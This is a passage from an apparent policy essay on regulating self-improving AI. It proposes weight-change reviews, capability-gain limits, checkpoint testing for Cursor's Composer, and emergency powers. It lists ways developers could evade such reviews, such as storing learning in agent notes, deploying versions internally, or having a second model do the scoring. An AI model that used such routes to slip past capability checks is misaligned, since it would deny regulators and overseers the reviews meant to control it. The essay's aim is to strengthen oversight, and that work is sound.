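A law could combine the tests by requiring a review whenever weights change and banning updates that produce a large gain in a dangerous capability. Reviews would depend on weight changes because they are the easiest to check, and bans on capability gains because they are closest to the danger. This approach partly follows *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), which recommends regulating uses and impact and relying on technical proxies only sparingly.

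Suppose the law exempts systems that can produce only a label, a score or an item from a catalogue. Thunderbird's filter and most ad rankers then need no review. Composer needs a review every five hours, so most reviews must be automatic. Each new checkpoint undergoes a short test of hacking and AI research skills, and its scores go into a public register. If the total gain since the last full evaluation exceeds a set limit, Cursor must stop releasing updates until outside experts have tested the model. If they find it has gained a prohibited capability, the ban applies.

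Cursor already tests each Composer checkpoint, so the extra cost might be modest until a full evaluation became necessary. Even short delays would slow Tab's training, however. A small company with a chatbot would have to pay for tests it doesn't run now. Services with personal adapters could keep costs down by thoroughly testing only a sample of the adapters.

The main way to evade this law would be to improve a system without triggering a review. A developer could store what an agent learns in its notes instead of its weights, or use each new version internally without releasing it. Reviews should therefore cover any lasting change to an agent that can write and run code, including changes to its memory and tools, and should take place before the developer's own staff use it. An agent may write a note every few minutes, so testing it at fixed intervals would be more practical than reviewing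 every note.

The own-output test could determine how strict the review is. If a system supplies its own score or decides whether to keep an update, the law could set a lower limit on capability gains and require a person to approve each version. Composer would keep the ordinary limit because its users supply the judgements, while an agent that edited its own weights would get the lower one. A developer might try to avoid the lower limit by having another of its models do the scoring, so the rule should treat all the developer's models as one system.

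A narrower ban would apply only to updates that meet all the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement roughly as an AI system improving its own architecture, training or code, becoming meaningfully more capable, and using the improved version to make further improvements. A ban on this combination would affect almost no current products, but a developer could escape it by avoiding any one part of the definition, for example by having one model improve another. A ban on updates that meet any one of the tests would be much harder to evade, but it would cover all seven kinds of system in the table.

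Any numerical limit will also need revising. In 1991, American export controls defined a supercomputer as a computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By the end of 2000, repeated increases had raised the threshold to 85 billion, and buyers could exceed any limit by linking many cheaper computers. Limits on AI capability could become outdated faster, because a gain that seems alarming one year may be available in a free model the next.

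*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a law's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the law still serves that purpose, and giving regulators the power to update it quickly. A stated purpose would help a court reject the renaming trick. A government can update rules quickly when it considers the matter urgent. Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to comply with the export controls of October 2022, and a year after those controls, the Commerce Department announced a rule that covered the new chips. The department waived the usual 30-day wait, and the rule took effect in less than a week.

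An emergency power could deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes such a power in the SAFE AI Act, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The power could cover an update that passed every test but proved dangerous in use, although, like a rollback, it couldn't undo damage already done.
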